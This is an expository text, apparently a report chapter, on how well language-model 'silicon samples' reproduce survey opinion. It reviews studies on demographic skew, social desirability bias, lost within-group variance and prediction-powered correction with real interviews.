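Even if everyone posted equally often, public text would give a distorted picture, because people don't write down everything they think. Suppose 40% of people hold an unpopular view, and they are half as likely to express it in public as other people are to express the opposite. The unpopular view then makes up

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 25%

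of the opinions in the text. Matching the writers to the census wouldn't help, since the missing opinions belong to people who are already in the sample. The distortion can also go the other way, because an anonymous forum may make a rare view look common.

Surveys of people have a milder version of the same problem, which researchers call social desirability bias. Some respondents give the answer they think others will approve of, particularly when speaking to an interviewer. A model trained on public text can learn about hidden views from anonymous posts, election results and published surveys, but preference training may then teach it to avoid expressing them.

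Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, looked for this bias in three preference-trained models, two versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. They created 5,441 personas from the traits of people in the 2020 ANES and asked each persona ten questions on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and gun regulation. For each question they decided which answer, if any, was socially desirable, such as increasing spending on government help with health insurance. The models gave the desirable answers more often than the human respondents did.

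Chapala and colleagues then tried remedies that survey researchers use with people. Two of the three models came closer to the human answers when the prompt asked what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, and used more neutral wording in places. Telling the model to be sincere or analytical did not consistently help. The evidence for rewording is limited, because most of the improvements might not carry over to other questions. Switching to the third person alone was the most reliable remedy, and it reduced the lean towards desirable answers for the smaller Llama model and for GPT-4.1 mini. It is worth trying because it only requires a change of wording.

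The results don't show that the models gave desirable answers *because* they were desirable. Nine of the ten questions had a clear desirable answer, and on all nine it was also the more left-wing answer. A model that reproduced liberals' opinions would show the same bias. Questions on which left and right largely agree would separate the two explanations better, but only two of the nine, on gender roles and drug addiction, came close.

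*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training after the initial stage affects models' answers. The study used vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people whose traits vary at random. In one experiment, about 500 Germans imagined they were landlords and rated how likely they would be to invite each applicant to view a property. Each vignette mentioned several traits, such as job, hobby, gender and sexual orientation, so respondents were less likely to notice which one the researchers were studying. Eleven open models rated the same vignettes without being assigned personas.

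On a five-point scale, people rated transgender applicants about 0.2 points lower than men who were not transgender. The largest Llama model showed almost the same penalty (0.18 points for trans women and 0.21 for trans men) before developers trained it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The version with that training rated both groups 0.05 points higher than men who were not transgender. This is only one pair of models, however, and the other four models without the later training showed little or no penalty. Models without that training also often failed to give a valid rating.

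Most of the trained models' favourable ratings disappeared when Weeber and colleagues tested for stereotyping less directly. They suspect that words like "trans" trigger behaviour the models learned in the later training, but did not examine that training. If they are right, a technique that gets people to reveal a prejudice may suppress it in a model, and pollsters studying hostility towards a minority should be especially wary of silicon samples.

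### The first large tests

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues made it possible to measure how closely models reproduce the opinions of particular groups by building OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys of Americans. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without assigning a persona, and used the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters as its distribution of opinion. They then scored each model against each of 60 demographic groups as 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance (W) between the model's distribution and the group's answers, so 1 would be a perfect match.

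Every model was further from the American public than the least typical of the 60 groups was. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models with preference training were also closest to different groups than models without it, as two of OpenAI's models show.

| Group | davinci, without preference training | text-davinci-003, with preference training |
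|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The table shows a liberal and upper-class shift in the newer model, which people often cite as proof that preference training made models liberal and upper-class. But the newer model was also further from every group in the table, including liberals and the well-off. On most questions it put over 99% of its probability on a single answer, and no real group would answer so uniformly.

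Telling the models which group to represent helped only a little. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. The models' answers usually moved closer to those of the group named in the prompt, but the improvement was similar for every group, so the groups that had been represented worst remained the worst represented.

Three months later, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic extended the approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, and tested one of the company's own models in three ways.

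When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even these matches could be poor. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, but 41% of Americans chose it.

Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. Its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes exaggerated the views held there. Asked as a Russian about sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, while about 31% of actual Russians chose that answer. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak the language.

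Most of the model's training text was in English and most of its raters were North American, so either could explain the pattern. But Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of preference training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on which countries the model resembled. This suggests that the text is the cause, at least for differences between countries. For differences within the United States, Santurkar and colleagues' comparison suggests that the raters are the cause, although the models they compared differed in more than preference training.

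Both studies relied on the probabilities that models assigned to answer letters, which turned out to be a poor way to draw a silicon sample. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 models on questions from the US Census Bureau and found that many favoured whichever answer was labelled A. After the researchers randomised the order of the answers to remove this effect, the models' answers were close to uniformly random.

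A model that answers at random can still appear to share a group's opinions. If its answers to a yes-or-no question are split evenly, it will be closer to a group that splits 55–45 (W = 0.05) than to one that splits 80–20 (W = 0.30), whoever those groups are. This may explain some of the apparent closeness between early models and people on low incomes. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results after changing the order of the answers, but that doesn't rule out this problem.

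### What newer models show

Later tests have found similar patterns in newer models, usually using written answers instead of letter probabilities. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, report that ChatGPT's values differ from those of the average American. Daryani and colleagues found that three of four recent models placed countries too far towards self-expression values. Pew's digital twins did worst for groups that included Republicans and Black adults.

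The most detailed recent test covers Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, gave questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. They asked each question 20 times in English, without a persona, and took the most common answer. They then compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. If a person and a model give the answers a and b to a question with R options, the score is

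1 − |a − b| / R,

averaged over all the questions. A difference of 0.05 between two groups therefore means that, on a five-point question, one group is on average a quarter of a point closer to the model.

| Comparison | Difference in average score | Equivalent on a five-point question |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden over Bulgaria | 0.090 | 0.45 points |
| Protestants over Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 | 0.26 points |
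| People most comfortable on their household income over those least comfortable | 0.039 | 0.19 points |
| Women over men | 0.010 | 0.05 points |

The models' answers were also closer to those of people with more education and more interest in politics. The patterns were broadly similar across all ten models, even though the models came from companies in the United States, France and China, which is good evidence of a shared skew. But the skew is modest. Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, so the choice of model made more difference than any of the traits. Even the comparison between models is a little misleading, because Opus 4.7 often chose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

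Some of the skew probably comes from particular topics. Several questions were about gay rights and gender equality, and the models either refused to answer them or gave liberal answers. Religious people are more likely to disagree with the liberal answers, and this alone could account for much of the difference in their scores.

Wightman and colleagues also checked whether Sweden did better than Bulgaria only because of population traits such as higher education. They reweighted every country to have the same mix of ages, incomes, occupations and other traits, and the differences between countries hardly changed. Personas that leave out the country are therefore likely to miss something important, even if they are otherwise detailed.

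Two of the results don't fit the idea that models favour whoever writes most online. People living on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than people in big cities were. People who spent the least time on the internet, who can't have written much of the training text, had above-average scores, as did people who spent the most.

Tests outside the West are scarcer. Lam and colleagues describe work by Tan and others (2026) in Singapore, where silicon samples were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Most Singaporeans are Chinese, but Christians are a minority, so a group's size can't fully explain how accurately its opinions are reproduced.

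A group that models represent better than others may still be represented poorly. *SocioBench* (2025), which uses ISSP data from more than 480,000 people in over 30 countries, reports that models predicted individuals' answers with only 30–40% accuracy. Detailed personas don't always change the answer. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), on half of the questions, models produced arguments for agreeing with the survey statement whatever the age, sex or education in the profile. The paper attributes this to preference training, but a general tendency to agree would produce the same result.

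### Machine bias

Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, dispute that models consistently favour any one group. They found a strong bias and little variation in the answers on each topic, but the direction of the bias changed at random between topics. For example, a model might resemble young graduates on immigration and elderly churchgoers on taxes. The preprint calls this account "machine bias" and contrasts it with two others, "representativity" and "social bias".

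| Account | What the errors should look like | Results that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Small for every group, given the right personas | Argyle and colleagues' results for partisan voters |
| Social bias | In favour of the same groups on most topics | Wightman and colleagues' results for income and education |
| Machine bias | In favour of a different group on each topic | Santurkar and colleagues' finding that generally liberal models gave conservative answers on religion |

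Verasight's synthetic voters don't fit any of the three very well, because the model pulled both parties towards the middle.

Santurkar and colleagues' data allow a more direct comparison of social bias and machine bias. For each model, they found the group it was closest to overall, then counted how many of 23 topics had the same closest group. The share ranged from 39% to 62%, averaged over traits such as income, religion and ideology. Strict social bias would put it near 100%, while pure chance would put it at about 20% for a trait with five equally likely groups, such as ideology. The results fall in between, though the closest group can easily change when the scores are only a few thousandths apart.

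Some errors that look random may come from how the model is tested. If a model tends to choose answer A, its answers could lean liberal on one topic and conservative on the next, depending on which answer the questionnaire lists first. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that the prompt, the way of picking an answer from the model's probabilities and the choice of score can all change conclusions about how well models match a country. Researchers should at least vary the order of the answers before deciding that a model has no consistent lean.

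The two accounts are also less opposed than they seem. Suppose a model's error on question q, measured in percentage points towards the liberal side, is

e_q = s + u_q,

where s is a lean common to all questions and u_q is a further error that averages zero, with a standard deviation σ. Social bias means that s is large compared with σ, and machine bias means that it is small. If s is 3 points and σ is 15, a study that averages 100 questions will estimate the lean with a standard error of 1.5 points (15/√100), and will probably detect it. But on any one question, the error will be towards the liberal side only about 58% of the time, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. One researcher could report that the model leans left, another that its errors are nearly random, and both would be right.

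Correcting a silicon sample by subtracting the 3-point lean in this example would reduce the typical error only from 15.3 points (√(3² + 15²)) to 15. If σ were 2 points instead of 15, the same correction would reduce it from 3.6 points to 2. A pollster can tell which case applies by comparing the model's answers with human answers to a few dozen older questions, then calculating the mean and standard deviation of the errors. The older answers may have been in the training data, so the errors on new questions could well be larger.

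*Synthetic social data* (2025) cites the machine-bias findings as part of a broader case against synthetic respondents, and argues that even small, unrepresentative samples of people often give more accurate results. This is plausible for a topic with a large u_q, since a pollster can't know how large u_q is without asking some people.

### Testing whether writing online matters

None of these studies isolates the effect of writing online. People who post a lot may be younger, more educated or more partisan than people who don't, and a model's answers could resemble theirs for any of those reasons. A better test would compare the model's answers with those of people who differ in how much they write online but are otherwise alike.

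1. Survey a random sample of people and record how often they post in public, preferably from their accounts and not from memory.
2. Match frequent posters with people who never post but have the same age, education and party.
3. Ask a model the same questions without a persona.
4. For each question, calculate W(model, non-posters) − W(model, frequent posters).

If writing online gives people more influence over the model, this difference should be positive on most questions. Under machine bias, it should be positive about as often as negative. The two groups need to be the same size, since a smaller sample's answers are noisier and will tend to look further from the model. Researchers should also run the test on versions of the model with and without preference training. If the difference appears only after preference training, that would suggest the raters caused it, whereas a difference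 already present before then would suggest it came from the training text.

The same survey could measure how much people hide. Researchers could ask the frequent posters for their private opinions and compare these with their posts. If the model's answers are closer to the posts than to the private opinions, the skew comes partly from what people are willing to write, as well as from who writes.

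Nobody seems to have published this test. The closest is Wightman and colleagues' comparison by time spent online, but people can spend hours online without writing anything, and the comparison didn't match people on age, education or party. A rough version might not need new interviews, because the European Social Survey has asked people whether they posted or shared anything about politics online in the past year, and it also records their age, education and party.

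## Checking whether the spread of opinion survives

A model could give the right average for every group and still be wrong about how much people within each group disagree. Boelaert and colleagues found that models' answers had too little variation and a shifting bias, and several later studies have found that simulated respondents are too alike. The usual check, the ratio of standard deviations, can miss this because a model may make people within a group agree too much while also placing the groups too far apart.

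### Two kinds of spread

The variance of the answers to a question has two parts. If group g makes up a share w_g of the population, with an average answer m_g and a variance v_g, and the overall average is m, then

total variance = Σ w_g · v_g + Σ w_g · (m_g − m)².

The part with v_g is the within-group variance, which measures how much members of the same group differ from one another. The rest is the between-group variance, which measures how far apart the group averages are. Here is an invented case with two equal groups and a five-point scale.

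| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, group A | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average answer, group B | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Within-group variance | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Variance between group averages | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Total variance | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Share of variance that group membership explains | 20% | 83% |

The overall average is 3 in both columns, and the ratio of standard deviations is √(1.20/1.25) = 0.98, so the model passes both checks. But it exaggerates the difference between the groups and understates the disagreement within them. A within-group variance of 0.2 could mean that 80% of group B answer 4 and the rest split evenly between 3 and 5. In that case nobody in the group disagrees with the policy, and a campaign looking for doubters there would wrongly conclude that there are none.

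The warning sign in the last row of the table is the easiest to check. A pollster can calculate it for any past question with a published breakdown by party, because each party's percentages give both its average and its variance.

### What the tests have found

*Answering the persona, not the person* cites an early test by James Bisbee and four other political scientists as evidence that synthetic answers vary too little. In 2023, they built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES and asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, to rate groups such as Muslims, immigrants and the two parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

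The average scores looked reasonable, all within one human standard deviation of the human averages, though that is a loose standard. On many questions the scores varied much less than human scores, especially on racial and religious groups. Synthetic partisans were also too hostile to the other side, and the parties' average scores were often off by 10 to 20 points. When Bisbee and colleagues used regressions to relate the scores to traits such as age and income, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

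They also showed how the lost variance could lead a researcher to plan too small a survey. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether hostility between the parties has grown since 2012. The number of people needed rises with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the size of the change. That ratio was 31.4/7.8 = 4.0 in the human data and 16.1/12.5 = 1.3 in ChatGPT's. Based on ChatGPT's data, 33 partisans would be enough for a 99% chance of detecting the change, but based on the human data, the survey would need nearly ten times as many.

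Three months later, the same prompt gave a different distribution of answers, because OpenAI had updated the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) described two ways models misrepresent identity groups. "Flattening" makes the members of a group too similar, and "misportrayal" gives them answers that real members wouldn't give. Kumagae and Kaneko match both to patterns in their own results. *Necessary for What?* (2026) points out that misstating what a group of people think can count as a harm even if no one acts on it.

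Kumagae and Kaneko's coverage score, described earlier, measures how far real respondents are from the nearest synthetic one. They also calculated a reverse score from the distance between each synthetic respondent and the nearest real one, again relative to the distances between real people. Together, the two scores show which fault a model has. On the ANES, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 nano left real people uncovered to about the same degree (1.35 and 1.37, where 1 is as good as another human sample). But Gemini's reverse score was 0.84, which means its respondents crowded around typical profiles, while GPT-5.4 nano's was 1.17, which means many of its respondents were unlike anyone in the survey.

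Generating more synthetic respondents fills the gaps slowly. On the World Values Survey, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 with 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real ones.

Two studies from autumn 2026 split the variance in survey answers into parts. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts: the person's country, nine details such as age and health, and ratings of 21 personal values. Suchecki and Florès then used regressions to measure how much of the variance in answers to 15 other questions these facts explained. The table gives the results as fractions of the variance in the human answers.

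| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance the persona leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Two of Gemini's synthetic respondents with the same 31 traits would mostly agree, while two people with those traits would often disagree. Suchecki and Florès call this "over-determination". It doesn't show up in the total variation, which is almost as large in Gemini's answers as in people's. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so he had no commercial reason to look for this problem.

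Some of the unexplained variance in people's survey answers is noise from careless answering, but that can't explain a difference this large. More than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer would have to be noise for GPT-5-mini's answers to be no more predictable than people's.

On six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers varied more than people's. For the question of whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, the variance explained by the persona was 1.22 times the total variance in people's answers.

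Synthetic respondents' opinions were also too closely connected across questions. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²,

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between questions. It would be 15 if the answers to the 15 questions were unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. It was 9.7 for people and 5.0 and 5.3 for the models.

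In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found the same thing with US political parties. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three surveys. The results below are for a survey of 622 online workers on issues such as climate policy, taxes and veterans' care. A value of 1 would match the human answers.

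| Model's figure divided by the human figure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within parties | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

This result from real data matches the invented case, with the simulated parties too far apart and their members too alike. The two open models showed the same pattern on the other two surveys, one of which was the General Social Survey. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme, but it answered all the questions in one request while the open models answered them separately, so the comparison doesn't show that stronger models are worse.

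### Why the answers bunch together

The most direct explanation is that models treat the persona as a stereotype, assuming that someone who cares about nature must worry about the climate. Suchecki and Florès calculated how much each fact in the persona contributed to the predictable part of the answers. When the question was how personally responsible people feel for reducing climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25% in people's. For support for reducing income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% in GPT-5-mini's answers and 14% in people's. Among people, the best predictor of both was the country they lived in.

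This is good evidence that the models rely too heavily on whichever fact most resembles the question. The prompt may have contributed to this, though, because the list of values always came right before the question.

The way software picks an answer can also remove variation. A setting called temperature, T, changes the model's probabilities pₖ to

pₖ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three answers. At a temperature of 1, a thousand identical personas would split in roughly those proportions. At 0.5 the split becomes 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 0 every persona gives the most likely answer.

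But this is probably not the main cause. Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini at a temperature of 0 and GPT-5-mini at 1, and Gemini's answers still varied more. When they asked the same GPT-5-mini persona the same question twice, the two answers matched 70.5% of the time. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that the persona's traits don't explain. This suggests that GPT-5-mini's probabilities are already lopsided before the software picks an answer.

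Preference training may explain why models' answers are lopsided. Suchecki and Florès cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human ratings significantly reduced the variety of models' output compared with training on example answers. They also cite Grief-Albert and colleagues (2026), who used Pew's survey panel to compare models before and after the later stages of training. The earlier versions gave distributions closer to people's and better preserved the differences between demographic groups. These findings fit the near-uniform answers that Santurkar and colleagues got from a preference-trained model. Preference training is the best-supported of the four explanations, although neither 2026 study of over-uniform answers tested it on its own models.

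Missing "don't know" answers are part of the problem, but they can't account for most of the missing variance. In Verasight's first experiment, only about 3% of people chose "don't know", while the models almost never did, according to FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025).

Losing the people who pay little attention to politics matters more. In the European data, 20.1% of human respondents said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with 0.1% of synthetic respondents. About 80% of Gemini's respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's said they were "quite interested", compared with a third of human respondents. Political scientists since Philip Converse in 1964 have argued that inattentive people form their opinions issue by issue, while engaged people hold the whole set of views that goes with their party. A sample of engaged people would therefore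 have opinions too neatly aligned.

Bang and colleagues' data support this idea only weakly. The researchers gave personas opinions that departed from their party's line, and made these departures more common among personas with little interest in politics. When they removed the link with political interest, the correlations between issues came slightly closer to those among human respondents.

### What the remedies fix and what they break

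Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy, but it makes each synthetic respondent less predictable, whereas variance within a human group comes largely from stable differences between people. A Republican who supports a carbon tax this week will probably still support it next week. In the invented case above, adding 0.8 of random variance would raise the model's within-group variance to the human figure of 1.0. If the original 0.2 was stable, two answers from the same respondent would then have a within-group correlation of only 0.2/1.0 = 0.2. The groups would also still be too far apart.

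Bang and colleagues measured this with a survey whose respondents had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. They adjusted every synthetic sample to match the human percentages within each party, then tried the usual remedies of raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and adding several kinds of life story. On Qwen, these weakened the links between unrelated issues, but the correlation between a respondent's repeated answers was only 33% to 59% of the human figure. Synthetic respondents moved from one side of the scale to the other in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% for people. A pollster who ran such a panel twice would be reporting only noise, which would look like about twice as much individual change as really occurs.

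The side effects of raising the temperature depend on the model. On Gemma, it hardly weakened the links between issues, and most of the synthetic respondents changed sides less often than people did. In Kumagae and Kaneko's tests, temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 barely changed how well the synthetic sample covered real people, but higher temperatures produced more respondents who were unlike anyone in the survey.

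Gong and colleagues found that asking a model to state the distribution of a group's answers usually estimates the group's spread better than sampling answers from the model does. But a stated distribution contains no individual respondents to study. If a model correctly states that 30% of Republicans favour one policy and 30% favour another, the share who favour both could still be anything from 0% to 30%.

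Adding detail to the personas hardly improved the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' digital twins, and it also gives the model more cues to over-use. But removing detail doesn't make the answers more varied. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three facts that mattered most for each question, the share of GPT-5-mini's answers that fell on the most popular option rose from 45% to 55%, and the model relied more on the remaining facts.

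In Kumagae and Kaneko's tests, showing the model all of a synthetic respondent's earlier answers, rather than at most three, improved coverage for all six models on both surveys. No language model did as well as a simple statistical model of the human percentages and the correlations between pairs of questions, although that baseline had the advantage of using the same people's answers. The method is also less practical for long questionnaires, because doubling the number of questions roughly quadruples the total length of the prompts.

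Bang and colleagues propose a more promising remedy, which is to give each persona quirks that stay the same every time it answers. Their software randomly assigns every synthetic respondent a level of political engagement, a rating for each of six values, and a lean on each issue relative to people with similar politics. One Republican might be noticeably more liberal than other Republicans on taxes but about the same on climate. The software then sharpens the model's probabilities so that answers repeat, and adjusts the results to match human percentages for each party.

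They compared the methods at 90% of human consistency, scoring each by how far its correlations between questions differed from the human ones. With Qwen on the ten-day survey, the personas with quirks scored 1.65 and the best alternative scored 2.15, compared with 1.10 between two human samples. The personas with quirks also had the lowest error for both open models on all three surveys. On GPT-6.1-Sol, whose probabilities aren't available and which therefore can't be sharpened, they did worse than the best alternative when both used party percentages (2.22 against 1.91).

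The quirks are random, so they make the sample as a whole more realistic but don't show *which* Republicans dissent. The method also needs the percentage of real people in each party who gave each answer to the same question, and those figures don't exist for a new question.

For Verasight, Morris and colleagues tried to restore "don't know" answers by instructing GPT-5.4 to give them a probability of 2% to 5% on presidential approval and 18% to 35% on obscure policies. This may produce a believable table, but the share of "don't know" answers then comes largely from the researchers' instructions.

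Adding current news made the sample more uniform. The model used the research summary to guide every persona's answers, so they moved towards the same national estimate.

### Why Pew and Verasight got opposite results

Pew found that digital twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Morris and colleagues found that THESEUS, Verasight's most elaborate silicon sample, made Democrats and Republicans too similar. The two findings concern different kinds of groups, and the methods differed in at least three ways, so the findings conflict less than they appear to.

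One difference is probably the form of the answer. Pew reports how often its twins' answers matched real people's, which implies that each twin gave a single answer, whereas THESEUS collected a probability for every option. Suppose 70% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats support a policy, a gap of 40 points. If a model that has learned these figures gives each persona its most likely answer, it will report 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. If it instead gives cautious probabilities of 62% and 38%, the gap will be only 24 points.

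Verasight's experiments fit this explanation. *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes the first one, which asked for one answer per persona. It overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points, according to the news site Futurism. The change of format can't explain everything, since Verasight also changed models. And Bang and colleagues' two open models exaggerated the party gap even though the software drew each answer at random from the models' probabilities.

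The way THESEUS assigned party to its personas probably matters more, because separate statistical models predicted their party, ideology and 2024 vote. If the software drew these traits independently, as the description suggests, it would have created too many personas with mixed loyalties. In a demographic group that is half Republican and half Democratic, where every Republican voted for Trump and every Democrat for Harris, independent draws would make half of the synthetic Republicans Harris voters. Even a perfect language model would then give similar answers for the two parties.

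This would also explain why THESEUS didn't understate how united Black voters, young people and graduates were, a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. Race, age and education came from real census records, not from a prediction. But Verasight's later forecasts of Senate races also understated demographic differences, so predicting people's politics can't be the only reason those differences shrink.

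The instructions on "don't know" may have narrowed the party gap too. If a quarter of supporters and a quarter of opponents in each party move to "don't know", a 40-point gap in support falls to 30 points.

The distortion also varies by question. Suchecki and Florès used the same method throughout and found that Gemini's differences between profiles were twice the human ones on whether most people can be trusted, but only about a quarter as large on interest in politics. Narrowing the group differences in every silicon sample would therefore be a mistake, and so would widening them. A better test is to give the same model the same personas, with real people's party and voting history, in both answer formats and compare each result with past human answers to similar questions.

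### When a minority is growing

Lost variance distorts results most when opinion is changing, because a new majority view starts as a minority view. Suppose a once-unpopular policy gains support in two parties of equal size, and two silicon samples are used to track the change. One gives each persona's most likely answer, and the other draws answers at a temperature of 0.5. To keep other errors out of the example, both start from the correct percentages for each party in each year.

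| Support for the policy | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 12% | 38% | 52% |
| Party B | 4% | 12% | 18% |
| Everyone | 8% | 25% | 35% |
| Silicon sample, likeliest answer | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Silicon sample, temperature 0.5 | 1% | 15% | 29% |

Support triples between years 1 and 5, but the first sample doesn't show it because opposition is still the most likely answer in both parties. Two years later, support in party A passes 50%, so all of the party's personas switch at once and the sample shows a 50-point surge when actual support has risen by 10 points. The second sample picks up most of the growth but still understates support by 6 to 10 points.

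Real models do lose minorities of this size, such as the fifth of Europeans who have no interest in politics. A chart in Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* has a marked region for options that more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents selected.

An outdated picture of opinion would make this worse. In year 5, a model that still describes opinion as it was in year 1 would put support at 8%, even if it reproduced that year's spread perfectly. If it always gave the most likely answer, it would put support at zero.

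Pollsters can use old surveys to check whether synthetic respondents reproduce less common opinions. They can list the answers that between 5% and 30% of people gave, then see what share of synthetic respondents chose each one. If no synthetic respondents chose many of these answers, a result of 0% on a new question may only mean that the view is not the most likely answer for any of the personas.

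## Correcting a silicon sample with fresh human answers

A pollster who asks a few hundred real people the same question can measure a silicon sample's average error and subtract it. The pollster doesn't need to know whether the error arises because the model's picture of opinion is out of date, skewed or both.

1. Take a large file that represents the population, such as census records, and have the model predict each person's answer.
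2. Interview a few hundred people chosen at random from the same population. Have the model predict their answers too, from the same kind of persona.
3. Subtract each interviewed person's predicted answer from the real one, and average the differences.
4. Add that average to the average prediction for the large file.

In symbols,

corrected estimate = (1/N) · Σ fⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ),

where N is the number of people in the file, n the number interviewed, f a predicted answer and y a real one.

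Suppose a model's predictions for 10,000 people put support for a policy at 62%. Among 500 people who were interviewed, the model's predictions put support at 61%, but 54% support the policy. The predictions for this group are 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

The interviews alone would have given 54%. The model predicted slightly less support among the people interviewed (61%) than in the population (62%), so the sample probably had a few too many opponents by chance. The correction adds one point to account for this.

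The variance of the estimate is approximately

sd(y − f)²/n + sd(f)²/N.

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40 and the predictions 0.20, the variance is 0.16/500 + 0.04/10,000 = 0.000324, which gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The 500 interviews alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and reaching 1.8 would take about 770 interviews. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the interviews, so predicting answers for a million people instead of 10,000 would hardly help.

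Machine-learning researchers introduced the method in 2023 as "prediction-powered inference". Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that when the method is used to estimate an average, its formula is the same as one survey statisticians published in 1976. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same connection. The statistics behind the method are therefore well understood.

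### What random selection contributes

If the interviewed people are selected at random, the average difference between their answers (y) and the model's predictions (f) is an unbiased estimate of the average difference in the whole population. Adding this estimate to the model's average prediction for the population cancels the model's error on average, however bad the predictions are, because the average of f plus the average of y − f is the average of y.

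Without random selection, the error may not cancel. If the people who agree to an interview are 4 points more supportive than the population, even after allowing for everything in their personas, the corrected estimate will be 4 points too high. Weighting can help, as in an ordinary poll, but the correction itself doesn't account for people who refuse to take part. With response rates now so low, nonresponse may be a bigger problem than the model's errors.

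Both sets of predictions must also come from the same model and prompt. Mozer warns that companies often update their models without notice. If an update raises every prediction by 3 points and the pollster reruns only the large file, the estimate rises by 3 points although nobody has changed their mind. The simplest protection is to generate both sets together.

### How many interviews the model saves

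The example above is generous to the model. Its figures imply a correlation of about 0.64 between predicted and real answers, while the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested averaged 0.20. If the predictions are on the right scale and the file is large, n interviews combined with a model are worth about

n/(1 − R²)

interviews, where R² is the square of that correlation. A correlation of 0.20 makes 500 interviews worth about 521.

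A model that gets the average right may therefore save no interviews, because the correction would have removed an error in the average anyway. To save interviews, the model has to predict *which* people support the policy. Stated distributions estimated a group's percentages better than sampled answers did, but they are little use here. If the model states one percentage for the whole country, everyone gets the same prediction, and the corrected estimate is the same as the estimate from the interviews alone.

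Weak predictions can even make the estimate less precise. To prevent this, statisticians multiply the adjustment by a weight, λ:

corrected estimate = average real answer + λ · (average prediction in the file − average prediction among the interviewed).

In the example, setting λ = 1 gives 54 + (62 − 61) = 55%, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model and gives 54%. The estimate is most precise when λ equals the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f, a ratio the pollster can estimate from the interviews.

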